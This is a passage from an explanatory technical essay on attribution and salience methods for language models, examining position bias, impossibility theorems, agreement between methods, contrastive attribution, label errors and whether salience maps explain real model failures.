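If a method has no preference among the 20 positions, each should rank first equally often. The table shows how far the actual results were from this even spread, measured by Jensen-Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the result for BERT, then ModernBERT.

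| Method | "Table", "the", full stop | Full stops and commas | Punctuation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.19, 0.22 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.23, 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.15, 0.12 | 0.23, 0.07 | 0.24, 0.03 |
| Plain gradients | 0.39, 0.24 | 0.53, 0.66 | 0.44, 0.05 |
| Grad · Input | 0.18, 0.11 | 0.37, 0.36 | 0.30, 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients, not multiplied by input | 0.15, 0.07 | 0.11, 0.16 | 0.23, 0.04 |
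| Integrated Gradients, multiplied by input | 0.17, 0.11 | 0.31, 0.34 | 0.31, 0.09 |

Plain gradients had the strongest position bias in five of the six cases. On ModernBERT, they strongly favoured the first token in texts made up of full stops and commas. With the third dataset, they had almost no position bias on ModernBERT but the strongest bias towards particular punctuation marks, at 0.56. Methods tended to have less position bias on ModernBERT than on BERT and more bias towards particular tokens, so a method's biases also depend on the model.

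In all six cases, the method whose preferred positions differed most from those of the other methods was also furthest from an even spread. The same was true for preferred tokens in four of the six cases. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an outlying method may be more likely to give unreliable explanations.

I am wary of treating this as a rule, because the pattern partly results from how the methods are compared. If most methods are close to an even spread, a method far from that spread will also be far from most of the others.

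Random labels also guarantee only that no position should matter. A trained model still computes its output from the tokens, and it may really be more sensitive to the first one. Kamp and colleagues reply that the methods disagree about the same model, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods. This is right if the methods measure the same thing, but a model can be sensitive to the first token even if removing that token has little effect.

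Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores couldn't resolve the disagreement between methods. On the third dataset, both were close to zero for every method, which suggests there was hardly any effect to explain.

The preferences were usually weaker when the models had learned a real task, detecting sentences about causes. Kamp and colleagues joined three such sentences and tested them in all six orders. If the same sentence always contained the strongest signal, each position should hold the top token equally often. With ModernBERT, the distance from this even spread was 0.01 for LIME and 0.11 for Partition SHAP. These distances aren't directly comparable with those in the table because they are based on three positions instead of 20.

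### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even perfectly computed scores can mislead us about a model's behaviour near an input, according to the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues mentioned earlier. It applies to methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, whose scores satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), the score of xᵢ depends only on fᵢ.

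Together, they fix the score of xᵢ in such a model at fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ), where x′ᵢ is the baseline value. The score therefore depends on only two points of the curve fᵢ. Suppose xᵢ = 2, fᵢ(2) = 1, and the curve is rising at that point. If fᵢ is 0 at the baseline, the score is 1. If fᵢ is 3 at the baseline, the score is −2. The model behaves the same way near xᵢ = 2 in both cases, so the sign of the score doesn't show whether a small increase in xᵢ would raise or lower the output.

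The general proof uses the same idea. It keeps the model's behaviour near the actual input fixed and changes its behaviour elsewhere so that the method gives any chosen score. The proof assumes that the input can vary within a range around its actual value and that the baseline reaches outside this range. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way inside the range and another way outside it. Neural networks are usually this flexible, but linear models aren't.

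The theorem then limits every rule for drawing conclusions from the scores alone. A rule's sensitivity is the probability with which it is guaranteed to detect a certain behaviour when it is present. Its specificity is the probability with which it is guaranteed not to report the behaviour when it is absent. For any such rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that is guaranteed to detect an effect 90% of the time can therefore be guaranteed to detect its absence only 10% of the time. Answering "yes" at random 90% of the time, without looking at the scores, gives the same guarantee.

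The theorem's implications for text are less clear, because it covers small changes to an embedding, while most users want to know what happens when a word is removed. If the baseline is a mask token and the edit replaces the word with that token, the edit leads to the baseline itself, so the first assumption doesn't hold. Shapley values can still mislead about this edit because of interactions, as they did when "ultimate" changed sign. For other replacement words, Bilodeau and colleagues say that a similar proof works if an input has more than a few possible values.

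*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) claims that scoring each feature separately fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves that scores for groups of features can succeed. This supports scoring some phrases as units, though the user still has to find the right groups.

Bilodeau and colleagues leave room for methods that answer a narrower question. For small enough changes to one input, the gradient reliably separates models whose output changes noticeably from those whose output barely changes. For larger changes, one can run the model on n randomly chosen values in the range. If each run has a probability p of revealing an effect, the probability of finding it is

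1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, 22 runs are enough to find the effect about 90% of the time. Testing many inputs that can change together takes far more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features that takes about 20,000. A question about a single word is usually much easier to answer. For example, a user can determine exactly whether any of 20 chosen replacements for "terrible" would change the predicted label with 21 runs, including one on the original sentence.

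### Is agreement evidence?

PAIR's advice to look for patterns that several methods share makes sense if the methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose deleting one word in ten would noticeably change a prediction. Each method highlights 80% of such words and 20% of the others. These numbers are invented, but they show why independence matters:

| Evidence | Probability that deleting the word matters |
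|---|---|
| One method doesn't highlight the word | 3% |
| One method highlights the word | 31% |
| Two methods with independent errors highlight it | 64% |
| A second method copies the first | 31% |

Real methods fall between the last two rows. Even methods that work as differently as LIME and Integrated Gradients can share a weakness, such as a baseline input on which the model behaves oddly.

Several methods give the same scores when a model is a weighted sum of its inputs, so close agreement on a real review may also mean that the model is roughly additive near that text. If it is, the scores should predict fairly well how the output changes when words are deleted, but this still needs to be tested.

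*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, by Xie and Al-Moubayed, shows how agreement can mislead. They scored 116 features, which are patterns in GPT-2's internal numbers rather than tokens. The scores explained a small classifier that predicted sentiment from these features. To measure each feature's actual effect, they changed it and recorded how much this shifted GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

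SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of Grad · Input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. They correlated with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28, and they didn't reliably predict the direction of those effects. For a linear classifier, the three methods gave identical scores because their formulas reduce to the same one, but the correlation with the size of the effects was still only 0.26.

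This is good evidence that methods can agree and still be inaccurate about the model a user cares about. It is weaker evidence that the methods were wrong, because the scores explained the small classifier, while the effects were measured on GPT-2's own output. The study also covers only one small model and one of its layers.

Developers can train a model to make attribution methods agree, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023). This agreement doesn't show that the scores are faithful. Developers can also build models whose importance scores hide what the models use.

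Neely and colleagues want researchers to stop judging attention-based explanations by how well they correlate with other methods, partly because there may be no single ideal ranking. They recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match their intuition. Their objection to correlation is sound, but the check they propose measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

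Disagreement can be useful when we know what each method measures. For example, if a word has a leave-one-out score of zero but a large Shapley value, this suggests that the word is redundant. Agreement also helps users decide what to test. Three methods singled out "hampered" in PAIR's review, so it would also have been a good word to edit.

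## Which answer should the scores explain when the model is wrong?

When a model's prediction differs from the gold label, a user can choose which of three quantities the scores explain. Scores for the predicted class show which words supported the model's answer, and scores for the gold class show which words supported the gold label. Scores for the difference between the two show which words led the model to choose its answer over the gold label. Researchers call this last approach contrastive attribution.

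### Two classes

Switching the class in a two-class classifier reverses the sign of every LIME score. It also reverses every sign in a Grad · Input or Integrated Gradients map of the probability, because a token whose gradient is g for "negative" has the gradient −g for "positive". It doesn't change a Grad L2 Norm map, because g and −g have the same length. The Grad L2 Norm map of a misclassified review is therefore the same for the predicted class and the correct one.

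These opposites are exact only for probabilities, since a word could raise both logits at once. In practice the difference seems small. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023), Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues scored words with layer-wise relevance propagation, once for the predicted class's logit and once for the difference between the two logits. On two sentiment datasets, the two sets of scores correlated at more than 0.99. A likely reason is that a two-class model's training loss depends on the logits only through the gap between them.

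### Three classes

Models for natural language inference read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). For the pair "The baby is not asleep" and "The baby is awake", the gold label is "entailment", but a hypothetical model predicts "contradiction". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that only two words matter, that their effects add up, and that the neutral logit is always 0.

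| Word | Contradiction logit | Entailment logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "awake" | 1.5 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

A map of the contradiction logit marks both "not" and "awake" as important, because both raised that logit. But "awake" raised the entailment logit slightly more, so it can't explain why the model predicted contradiction. A map of the entailment logit shows that the model responded to "awake", but not why entailment, the gold answer, scored lower. Only a map of the difference between the two logits singles out "not" as the word that favored contradiction.

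Deleting the words confirms this. Without "awake", "contradiction" still leads by 2.0 to 0.5. Without "not", "entailment" leads by 1.6 to 1.5, but this new prediction is also wrong, because "The baby is asleep" contradicts "The baby is awake".

Explaining the probability of "contradiction" instead of its logit goes part of the way. If gₖ is the gradient of the logit of class k and pₖ is that class's probability, then the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability is

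∇ log p_pred = Σₖ pₖ × (g_pred − gₖ)

This is an average of the contrasts with all the classes, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the probabilities are 0.78 for "contradiction", 0.19 for "entailment" and 0.02 for "neutral", and Grad · Input gives "not" 0.34 and "awake" 0.02. The average works here because the gold label, "entailment", has most of the remaining probability. If "neutral" had a probability of 0.20 and "entailment" 0.01, the scores would mostly show why the model predicted "contradiction" rather than "neutral".

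Scores for the gold class alone have a related weakness. In *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?*, Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) computed Integrated Gradients towards the gold label and examined inference examples that models had got wrong. A negative score means the word pushed the model away from the gold label. With three classes, the word may have pushed it towards either of the other two, so the score doesn't show that the word supported the wrong answer the model gave.

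### Contrastive attribution

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three attribution methods to explain why a model produced one token instead of another. If q(t) is the model's output for the token it produced and q(a) is its output for the alternative, which they call the foil, the explained output is

D(x) = q(t | x) − q(a | x)

The scores of token i, with embedding eᵢ, are then:

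- Contrastive Grad · Input: eᵢ · ∇ᵢD(x)
- Contrastive erasure: D(x) − D(x without i)
- Contrastive gradient norm: the size of ∇ᵢD(x), which Yin and Neubig measure by adding up the absolute slopes

For Grad · Input and erasure, subtracting the alternative's map from the prediction's map gives the contrastive map. The same is true for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values if both maps use the same baseline, but not for gradient norms. If a token's gradient is (2, 1) for both answers, changing the token moves them equally, so its contrastive score is zero. If the gradients are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), the token's two ordinary scores are still equal and subtracting them gives zero, but its contrastive score is large.

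Yin and Neubig's main interest was text generation, where a model selects each token from tens of thousands. GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary methods usually give the highest score to the last word, "from", which rules out verbs without "-ing". That doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than another verb in the same form. The contrastive scores for "barking" over "crying" highlighted "dog", while those for "barking" over "walking" highlighted "stop". The contrastive explanation of a prediction therefore depends on which alternative is used.

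They also tested whether the scores point to the word that determines the correct grammatical form, such as "Katherine" in "Katherine can't help herself". Contrastive scores ranked these words higher overall, while ordinary scores didn't always beat random ones. As with the grammar tests described earlier, this mainly shows that the scores are plausible.

In a user study, ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a text and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had given the higher probability. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, which gave 4,000 guesses. The model was right in half of the sentences. The table shows how often the students guessed its choice correctly.

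| Scores shown | All sentences | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| Grad · Input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive Grad · Input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% |

Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions helped significantly more than the ordinary ones, after allowing for differences between students and word pairs, but the gains are only about 1.5 percentage points. When the model was wrong, students with contrastive scores did about as well as chance. Each of those percentages is based on about 400 guesses, so the margin of error is roughly five points. The study therefore gives little reason to think that contrastive scores help people foresee errors. It didn't test the easier task of debugging a known error, where the person already knows which word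 the model chose.

Contrastive scores also don't always differ much from ordinary ones. Eberle and colleagues trained models to recognise five medical occupations from short biographies, and compared both kinds of scores with words that people had marked as reasons. In most cases the two kinds agreed with people's choices about equally well. People marked eight words on average when explaining why someone was, say, a surgeon, but four when explaining why that person was a surgeon rather than a physician. In one biography, they left "medical degree" out of the contrastive explanation, as it fits both occupations.

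A contrast should matter most for words that support both answers, such as "medical degree" or "awake". Many of the dentist and surgeon biographies contained obvious keywords, so the comparison may have included few words that supported both answers. It also doesn't show whether the two kinds of scores would be equally similar for wrong predictions, where the alternative was a close rival.

### Choosing the class in LIT and other tools

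In LIT's interface, the user can change which class is explained by changing the label field. PAIR suggests using this to find which features would encourage a different prediction. For the example with the baby, a user would request one map for "contradiction" and another for "entailment". Subtracting one map's Grad · Input scores from the other's gives the contrastive map, if the model returns gradients of logits and LIT hasn't rescaled the two maps separately.

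With gradient methods, a developer can avoid the subtraction. The code that connects the model to LIT calculates the gradients, and PAIR lets the developer decide which output they describe. Choosing the difference between two logits would also make Grad L2 Norm contrastive.

PAIR advises people investigating a wrong label in a finished product to find the most influential tokens and then check which other labels the model might have predicted. This check is worth doing before choosing which label to compare with the prediction. If the gold label came a distant third, a user may want one map that compares the prediction with the gold label and another that compares it with the runner-up.

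Other tools have different defaults. The gradient code in ferret, a Python library for explaining text classifiers, explains class 1 unless the user changes it. With a three-class model, class 1 may be neither the predicted class nor the gold label. InterpretDL, another library, explains the predicted class if the user supplies no label, and can explain the class's probability, its logit or the loss. The loss rises as the probability falls, so explaining the loss reverses the meaning of the scores' signs. Two people who run the same method on the same sentence in different tools may therefore be explaining different outputs.

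### Generated answers

A generated answer contains many predictions, so the user must decide where it went wrong and what the model should have written there. In the earlier example, a model answered $995 to a maths problem whose answer was $895. If its tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the user can contrast "9" with "8" at the first digit of the final answer. But if the model had already written "995" in its working, the final answer may just be a copy. In that case the scores will point to the working, and the contrast belongs at the step where the model first wrote "995".

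*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of real failures, uses a fixed procedure to choose the alternative. The researchers check the model's ten most likely tokens at the point of failure and take the highest-ranked one that would plausibly lead to a more correct answer. If there is none, they consult a stronger model from the same family, and if that fails too, they choose a token themselves. Deciding what is plausible takes judgement, but a user can test the choice by inserting the token and letting the model continue. If the answer is still wrong, the scores probably explain a difference that didn't matter.

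Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone specifies five things:

- the quantity explained, such as a logit or a probability
- what stays fixed during the calculation
- the part of the output explained
- the process by which the model generates text
- which tokens can receive scores

In one of Nguyen's examples, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive a score, "Le chien est" scores highly for "noir", because those words help the model predict what comes next. If only the prompt can receive scores and the French words stay fixed, "black" scores highly. Both sets of scores can be right, but only the second shows which English word accounts for "noir".

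Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding that the prompt didn't matter because the model's own words have high scores. A prompt can also influence an answer through the words the model has already written.

Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to short answers to 120 questions. The tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the total importance, slightly more than the question's 25%. The system prompt received 10%, and formatting tokens received the rest. When Nguyen excluded the generated tokens from scoring, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed, and on average fewer than three of the original top five stayed in the top five.

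The choice between logit, log-probability and probability also changed the rankings, even for the same output token, with rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62. The simpler gradient methods, Grad · Input and Grad L2 Norm, are less affected because they must rank the input tokens identically for probability and log-probability. The gradient of a probability is the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by the probability, which is the same number for every input token. Integrated Gradients can give different rankings for the two because the probability changes between the baseline and the actual text.

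Inaccurate calculation may also have contributed. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many component networks. As the embeddings moved away from the baseline, the model kept switching between components, and the scores didn't add up to the change in output as they should. In a test on 60 of the questions, the typical error ranged from 47% to 121% of that change, depending on the number of steps.

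Some methods avoid the choice of a single token by explaining a longer passage. *DeltaTrace* (2026) masks parts of the prompt and divides the resulting change in the model's score for a fixed passage, which can be the whole response, among the masked tokens. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define the score of a prompt token as

A = log [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt without the token's value)]

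The lower probability comes from averaging over all the tokens that could stand in the original token's place, weighted by their probability under the model, rather than from deleting the token. If a response has a probability of 0.02 with the original token and 0.005 on average without it, the score is log 4, or about 1.39.

A wrong response may share nearly all its words with the right one, so a high score for the whole response may have nothing to do with the error. Here too, a user can score the wrong response and a minimally corrected version, then take the difference. LIT's Sequence Salience can also explain a target text the user supplies, so it can display a map for the correct answer. With Grad L2 Norm, however, subtracting the two maps would be misleading for the reason given above.

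All of these calculations keep the response fixed. A prompt word with a high score made the original response more likely, but you have to run the model again without that word in the prompt to see what it would write.

### Can the scores show that the gold label is right?

Importance scores can't show which answer is correct, whichever output they explain. Suppose someone has mistakenly labelled "a gripping film about chess" as negative, and the model predicts "positive". The contrastive map may give "gripping" the highest score. From the same scores, a reader who trusts the label will conclude that "gripping" misled the model, while a reader who has noticed the mistake will conclude that it was good evidence for the right answer.

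A mismatch between prediction and gold label can have at least four sources:

| Source | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading cue | "not" pushes the model towards "contradiction" although the sentences agree | Edit the cue and compare with edits to other words |
| Missed cue | the model treats "She is teetotal" and "She drinks wine" as neutral | Replace "teetotal" with "someone who never drinks alcohol" |
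| Ambiguous text | a review calls a film "so bad it's good" | Ask several people to label it independently |
| Wrong label | "a gripping film about chess" is labelled negative | Ask people to reread the text |

Contrastive scores are most useful for finding misleading cues. A missed cue may score close to zero, just like an irrelevant word, so the user has to know the language well enough to notice that it should have mattered. Importance scores cannot establish whether a text is ambiguous or its label is wrong, because those questions are about the text and its annotation. An error may also have more than one source, for example when a model misses a cue in a text that people also find confusing.

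### How common are wrong labels?

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten well-known test sets. Trained models flagged labels that looked unlikely, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The estimated error rate was 2.9% for IMDB film reviews, 3.9% for Amazon reviews and 1.1% for a collection of newsgroup posts.

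Many of these "errors" are labels that workers disagreed about. Of the 725 IMDB reviews counted as mislabeled, 173 had a majority for the opposite label, and the other 552 had no majority for any answer. Clear mistakes therefore affected about 0.7% of the 25,000 reviews. Workers also upheld the original label for 585 of the 1,310 reviews that the method had flagged, so a prediction that differs from the label is weak evidence on its own that the label is wrong.

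Even when few labels are wrong, they can account for a large share of the cases where the model and the label disagree. Suppose 30 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a two-class model classifies 95% of the texts correctly, whether or not their labels are right. It will disagree with about 49 correct labels and 28 wrong ones, so more than a third of its apparent errors will be label errors. If only 7 labels are wrong, close to the rate of clear mistakes for IMDB, the share is still about 12%. This assumes that the model doesn't learn the annotators' mistakes. On two image datasets, Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced wrong labels more often than smaller ones did. Those label errors don't appear among the disagreements because the model's answer matches the wrong label.

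*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports a much higher rate of annotation errors, about 42% of the examples it checked from two datasets for translating sentences into formal logic. Correcting the errors raised the measured accuracy of language models by 11 to 23 percentage points. These annotations include logical formulas, which are harder to get right than a choice between "negative" and "positive", so the figure is weak evidence about error rates in sentiment datasets.

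The model's confidence can help decide which labels to check first. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used several language models to relabel existing datasets and flagged examples where the models strongly disagreed with the original label. The more confident the models were, the more often a flagged label was wrong. Confidence can't replace a human check, because a misleading cue can also make a model confident.

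Researchers should check the gold label before looking at a salience map, so that a sensible-looking map doesn't influence their decision. Several people should label the text without seeing the prediction or the gold label. If they agree with the gold label, a contrast between it and the prediction addresses a real error. If they agree with the model, the model made no error to explain, although the scores can still show whether it relied on sensible words. If they disagree with each other, the contrast still shows what separated the two answers for the model, but nobody should describe the highest-scoring word as the cause of a mistake.

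## Have the scores explained real errors?

Developers mostly use salience maps when a model makes a mistake that nobody planted. To find out whether the scores explain such mistakes, researchers need a collection of real errors, a rule for deciding when a map contains an explanation, and a test that could show the explanation is wrong. Few studies have had more than one of these.

### Failures on four benchmarks

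*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* collected 926 failures on four standard benchmarks. Two thirds came from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the rest from the version with 4 billion.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable failures | Average input in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | multi-step tasks with software tools | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
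| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

The researchers could use a failure only if they found the first wrong token and an alternative that led the model to a correct answer when they substituted it. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which means that the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability. The researchers then used AttnLRP to explain the difference between the two logits. Most of the excluded failures had no alternative that led to a correct answer. On EvalPlus, the researchers also often couldn't identify the first wrong token.

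The usable failures are therefore unusual, because changing a single token was enough to correct the answer. One substitution won't correct the answer if the model can't solve the problem or makes several small mistakes. Using only single-token failures makes the contrast clear, but it leaves out about 730 of the 926.

Even the position of the error was sometimes uncertain. Four large language models each proposed a first wrong token, and people then checked the cases where at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models chose the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens within three positions of each other in 87% to 89%. A difference of three positions can matter a lot, because contrastive scores explain the choice of only one token.

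The researchers judged that the map of the input was enough to reveal the reason for most usable failures on every benchmark except MATH. In a supplementary analysis of IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH combined, the map was enough in 34 of 57 cases, or 60%. But the percentages in the table imply about 145 usable cases for those three benchmarks, so the exact share is uncertain. If 60% held for all usable failures, the maps would have explained about 13% of the original 926.

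When the map didn't explain an error, the researchers built an attribution graph, which traces relevance between tokens from layer to layer. Many MATH failures still remained unexplained. In one, Qwen3-0.6B had to continue the value of 1.0175²⁰ (about 1.41) after "1.4" and chose "0". In such a case, the prompt may contain no misleading word. The model seems to have miscalculated, and input scores can't show how.

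In another MATH failure, the graph attributed the preference mainly to the token that marks the start of the text. The researchers exclude such tokens when scaling the maps because these tokens often get very high scores. This makes the other words easier to compare, but a reader who looks only at them would miss the largest influence.

### The instruction not to use commas

In the researchers' main example, a user asks for a Japan trip itinerary in the style of Shakespeare and forbids commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have followed the rule. In the contrastive map, the word "commas" had no negative score, so the instruction apparently didn't push the model away from the comma. For Qwen3-4B, the same word had a clearly negative score.

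The researchers call this "underweighting" a relevant token, and it was their most common diagnosis on all four benchmarks. Among 20 IFEval failures, they classified 70% as underweighting, 5% as overweighting an irrelevant token and 25% as both.

An appendix suggests a different reading of the comma example. It compares AttnLRP with a gradient method, which gave its strongest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". AttnLRP gave more importance to "not allowed" and "commas". If "commas" was important but its score wasn't negative, the score was presumably positive, which would mean that mentioning commas made the model more likely to write one. The model would then have responded to "commas" but not properly to "not".

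A what-if edit that deletes the sentence forbidding commas could distinguish these explanations. If the gap between the logits for the comma and "and" stays the same, the model ignored the instruction. If the gap shrinks, the instruction was encouraging the comma, and repeating it more forcefully might make the comma even more likely.

This example shows only that AttnLRP's map is more plausible than the gradient map, though the researchers also take it as a sign that AttnLRP is more faithful. The model had just broken the rule, so it may well have depended more on "Japan" than on the rule.

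### Masking the highest-scored tokens

The researchers also took 60 random failures and masked the highest-scored tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction. This test doesn't depend on how sensible a map looks.

| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Failures in which the top prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
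| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

This is fairly good evidence that the two LRP methods rank tokens better than the gradient method for this purpose, because all three were tested on the same failures. The researchers suggest that developers could use the top-ranked tokens to decide which parts of a prompt to rewrite.

The figure of 1.7 tokens is harder to interpret because the paper reports no comparison with random tokens. The test also counts every change as a success, even if the model switches to another wrong token. With "halls" masked, for example, the model might predict a noun to replace the masked one instead of predicting the comma, which would count as a success even though the model was no better at following the rule.

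The test also doesn't support the most common diagnosis, that the model gave some words too little weight. It masks tokens with high positive scores, which are supposed to have caused the error. Checking for underweighting requires editing the neglected words themselves, as in the comma example.

### Reading the maps by hand

Two of the researchers decided independently whether each map explained the failure and, if so, what type of failure it was. Their agreement was low at first:

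| Benchmark | Agreement on whether the map or graph explained the failure | Agreement on the type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71% of 21 cases | 39% of 18 cases |
| MATH | 50% of 16 cases | 40% of 5 cases |
| EvalPlus | 47% of 19 cases | 58% of 12 cases |
| EvalPlus, after discussion | 88% of 34 cases | 83% of 24 cases |

Two people assigning the three types at random, in the final IFEval proportions of 70%, 5% and 25%, would agree about 56% of the time, which is more than the researchers' initial 39%. After discussing their definitions, the researchers agreed much more often, but they report the improvement only for EvalPlus.

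Agreement after a discussion shows that two readers can apply the same definitions, but it is weaker evidence that they have found the causes of the errors. The readers knew that each answer was wrong and what the model should have written, so they had a good idea of which words ought to have mattered. A useful control would be to mix in maps with shuffled scores, without telling the readers, and count how often they still considered the error explained.

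One failure shows how much a score map's value as an explanation depends on its reader. The prompt asked for two names for a tonic in double angle brackets, then continued, "First repeat the request above word for word". The model repeated the request correctly, but then wrote "First" instead of opening the brackets. In the map, "First" had a large positive score, while the words about brackets had substantial negative ones. The researchers decided that the map explained little and turned to an attribution graph.

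Another reader could reasonably say the map explains this error quite well. The model may have kept copying the prompt, where "First" is the next word after the request. Changing the instruction to "Begin by repeating the request" would test this. If the model then wrote "Begin" after the repeated request, copying would be a very likely cause.

The researchers also ran larger Qwen3 models on the IFEval failures. These models usually preferred the correct token, and their scores were more negative overall. That is partly expected, because AttnLRP scores add up roughly to the logit difference, which is negative when a model prefers the correct token. The change in the instructions' scores is more informative. They went from non-negative in the smallest model to clearly negative in the larger ones, which fits the diagnosis that the smallest model underweighted the instructions, at least on average.

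### Errors from wrong training labels

Some errors arise because annotators mislabelled texts or images in the training data. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) examined whether salience maps reveal this in image classifiers. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs with 10% of the training labels flipped. They compared its map for a mislabelled image with the map from a network trained with the correct label for that image.

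The maps looked alike for every method tested. Their structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look, was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. Someone looking at the map for a bird labelled "dog" would therefore probably not notice anything wrong.

The maps may still have been faithful. The network's accuracy on the training images was 93.2%, so it may not have learned many of the wrong labels. If it still classified the mislabelled bird as a bird, and for the same reasons, the maps should match. Several methods also ignore the sign of the gradient, so their maps can look the same for "bird" and "dog" in a two-class model.

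The similarity measure can also give a high score to two maps that look alike to a person but differ on which pixels matter most. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of the same clothing images from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The structural similarity was 0.70, but the correlation between the pixel rankings was almost zero.

In one study, 54 people saw images of dogs with a model's predictions and salience maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a normal model and 1 or 2 for a model trained on flipped labels. Participants overwhelmingly rejected models because of the wrong predictions, not the maps. Adebayo and colleagues note that this may be due to the task, because people can often tell without the maps that a dog's breed is wrong.

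In later, related tests on text, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in film reviews, and Zafar and colleagues randomized a classifier's last layers. A direct text version of the flipped-label test is harder to find, although it would be easy to run. One could flip the labels of 10% of the reviews in a training set, select those whose wrong label the model learned, and compare their maps with maps from a model trained on the correct labels.

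### Misclassified film reviews

Kariyappa and colleagues used misclassified reviews to compare attribution methods, including their own. In one, the reviewer remembers seeing a Disney film about Greyfriars Bobby, a loyal dog from Edinburgh, and complains that the film used the wrong breed. The review is labelled "negative", but a fine-tuned GPT-2 predicted "positive". The attribution maps colour sentences green if they support "positive" and red if they oppose it.

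Kariyappa and colleagues judge these maps by whether the colours match the sentiment of the sentences. On two such errors, only the maps from Kernel SHAP and their own two methods matched. They call the maps from Grad · Input, LRP and Integrated Gradients incorrect, and conclude that methods that run the model on altered texts are the most helpful when a model is wrong.

This standard assumes that the model reads each sentence as a person would, but the error gives reason to doubt that. The table shows two made-up classifiers that both predict "positive" for such a review. Each number is one part's effect on the difference between the two logits ("positive" minus "negative").

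| Part of the review | A person's reading | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| childhood memories | positive | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| complaint about the breed | negative | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| total | negative review | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Classifier A treats the complaint as negative but gives too much weight to the memories. Classifier B treats the complaint as positive, perhaps because it contains the word "wonderful". A faithful map colours the complaint red for A and green for B. Kariyappa and colleagues' standard would reject the map for B, even though it is correct and is the only map that reveals B's mistake.

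Their preferred maps may still be right. All three methods that passed use the model's predictions on partial texts, so the red sentences may have lowered the score for "positive". Removing the complaint and running the model again would be better evidence than the complaint's ordinary meaning. The prediction should become more positive for a classifier like A and less positive for one like B.

Kariyappa and colleagues supported their examples with a larger test on seven datasets. They started with a fully masked text, restored its parts from the highest score to the lowest, and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way. On film reviews, their better method reached 0.97, against 0.96 for Kernel SHAP, 0.90 for Integrated Gradients and 0.86 for random scores. It also did best when they restored the most negative parts first, which they consider especially useful for debugging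 a wrong prediction.

These results combine correct and wrong predictions. The test used 500 random reviews and a classifier with 94% accuracy, so probably only about 30 of the predictions were errors. A method that averaged 0.98 on the correct predictions and 0.81 on the errors would get 0.97 overall. The results are good evidence about the method in general, but they provide little evidence about errors, the cases the examples are supposed to illustrate.

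### Faithfulness on wrong predictions

Few studies compare how faithful a method's scores are on correct and wrong predictions. Most of the tests described so far report an average over both. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* examined only failures, while Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues kept only questions that the models had answered correctly. So it is unclear whether a method that does well on average is equally faithful on errors.

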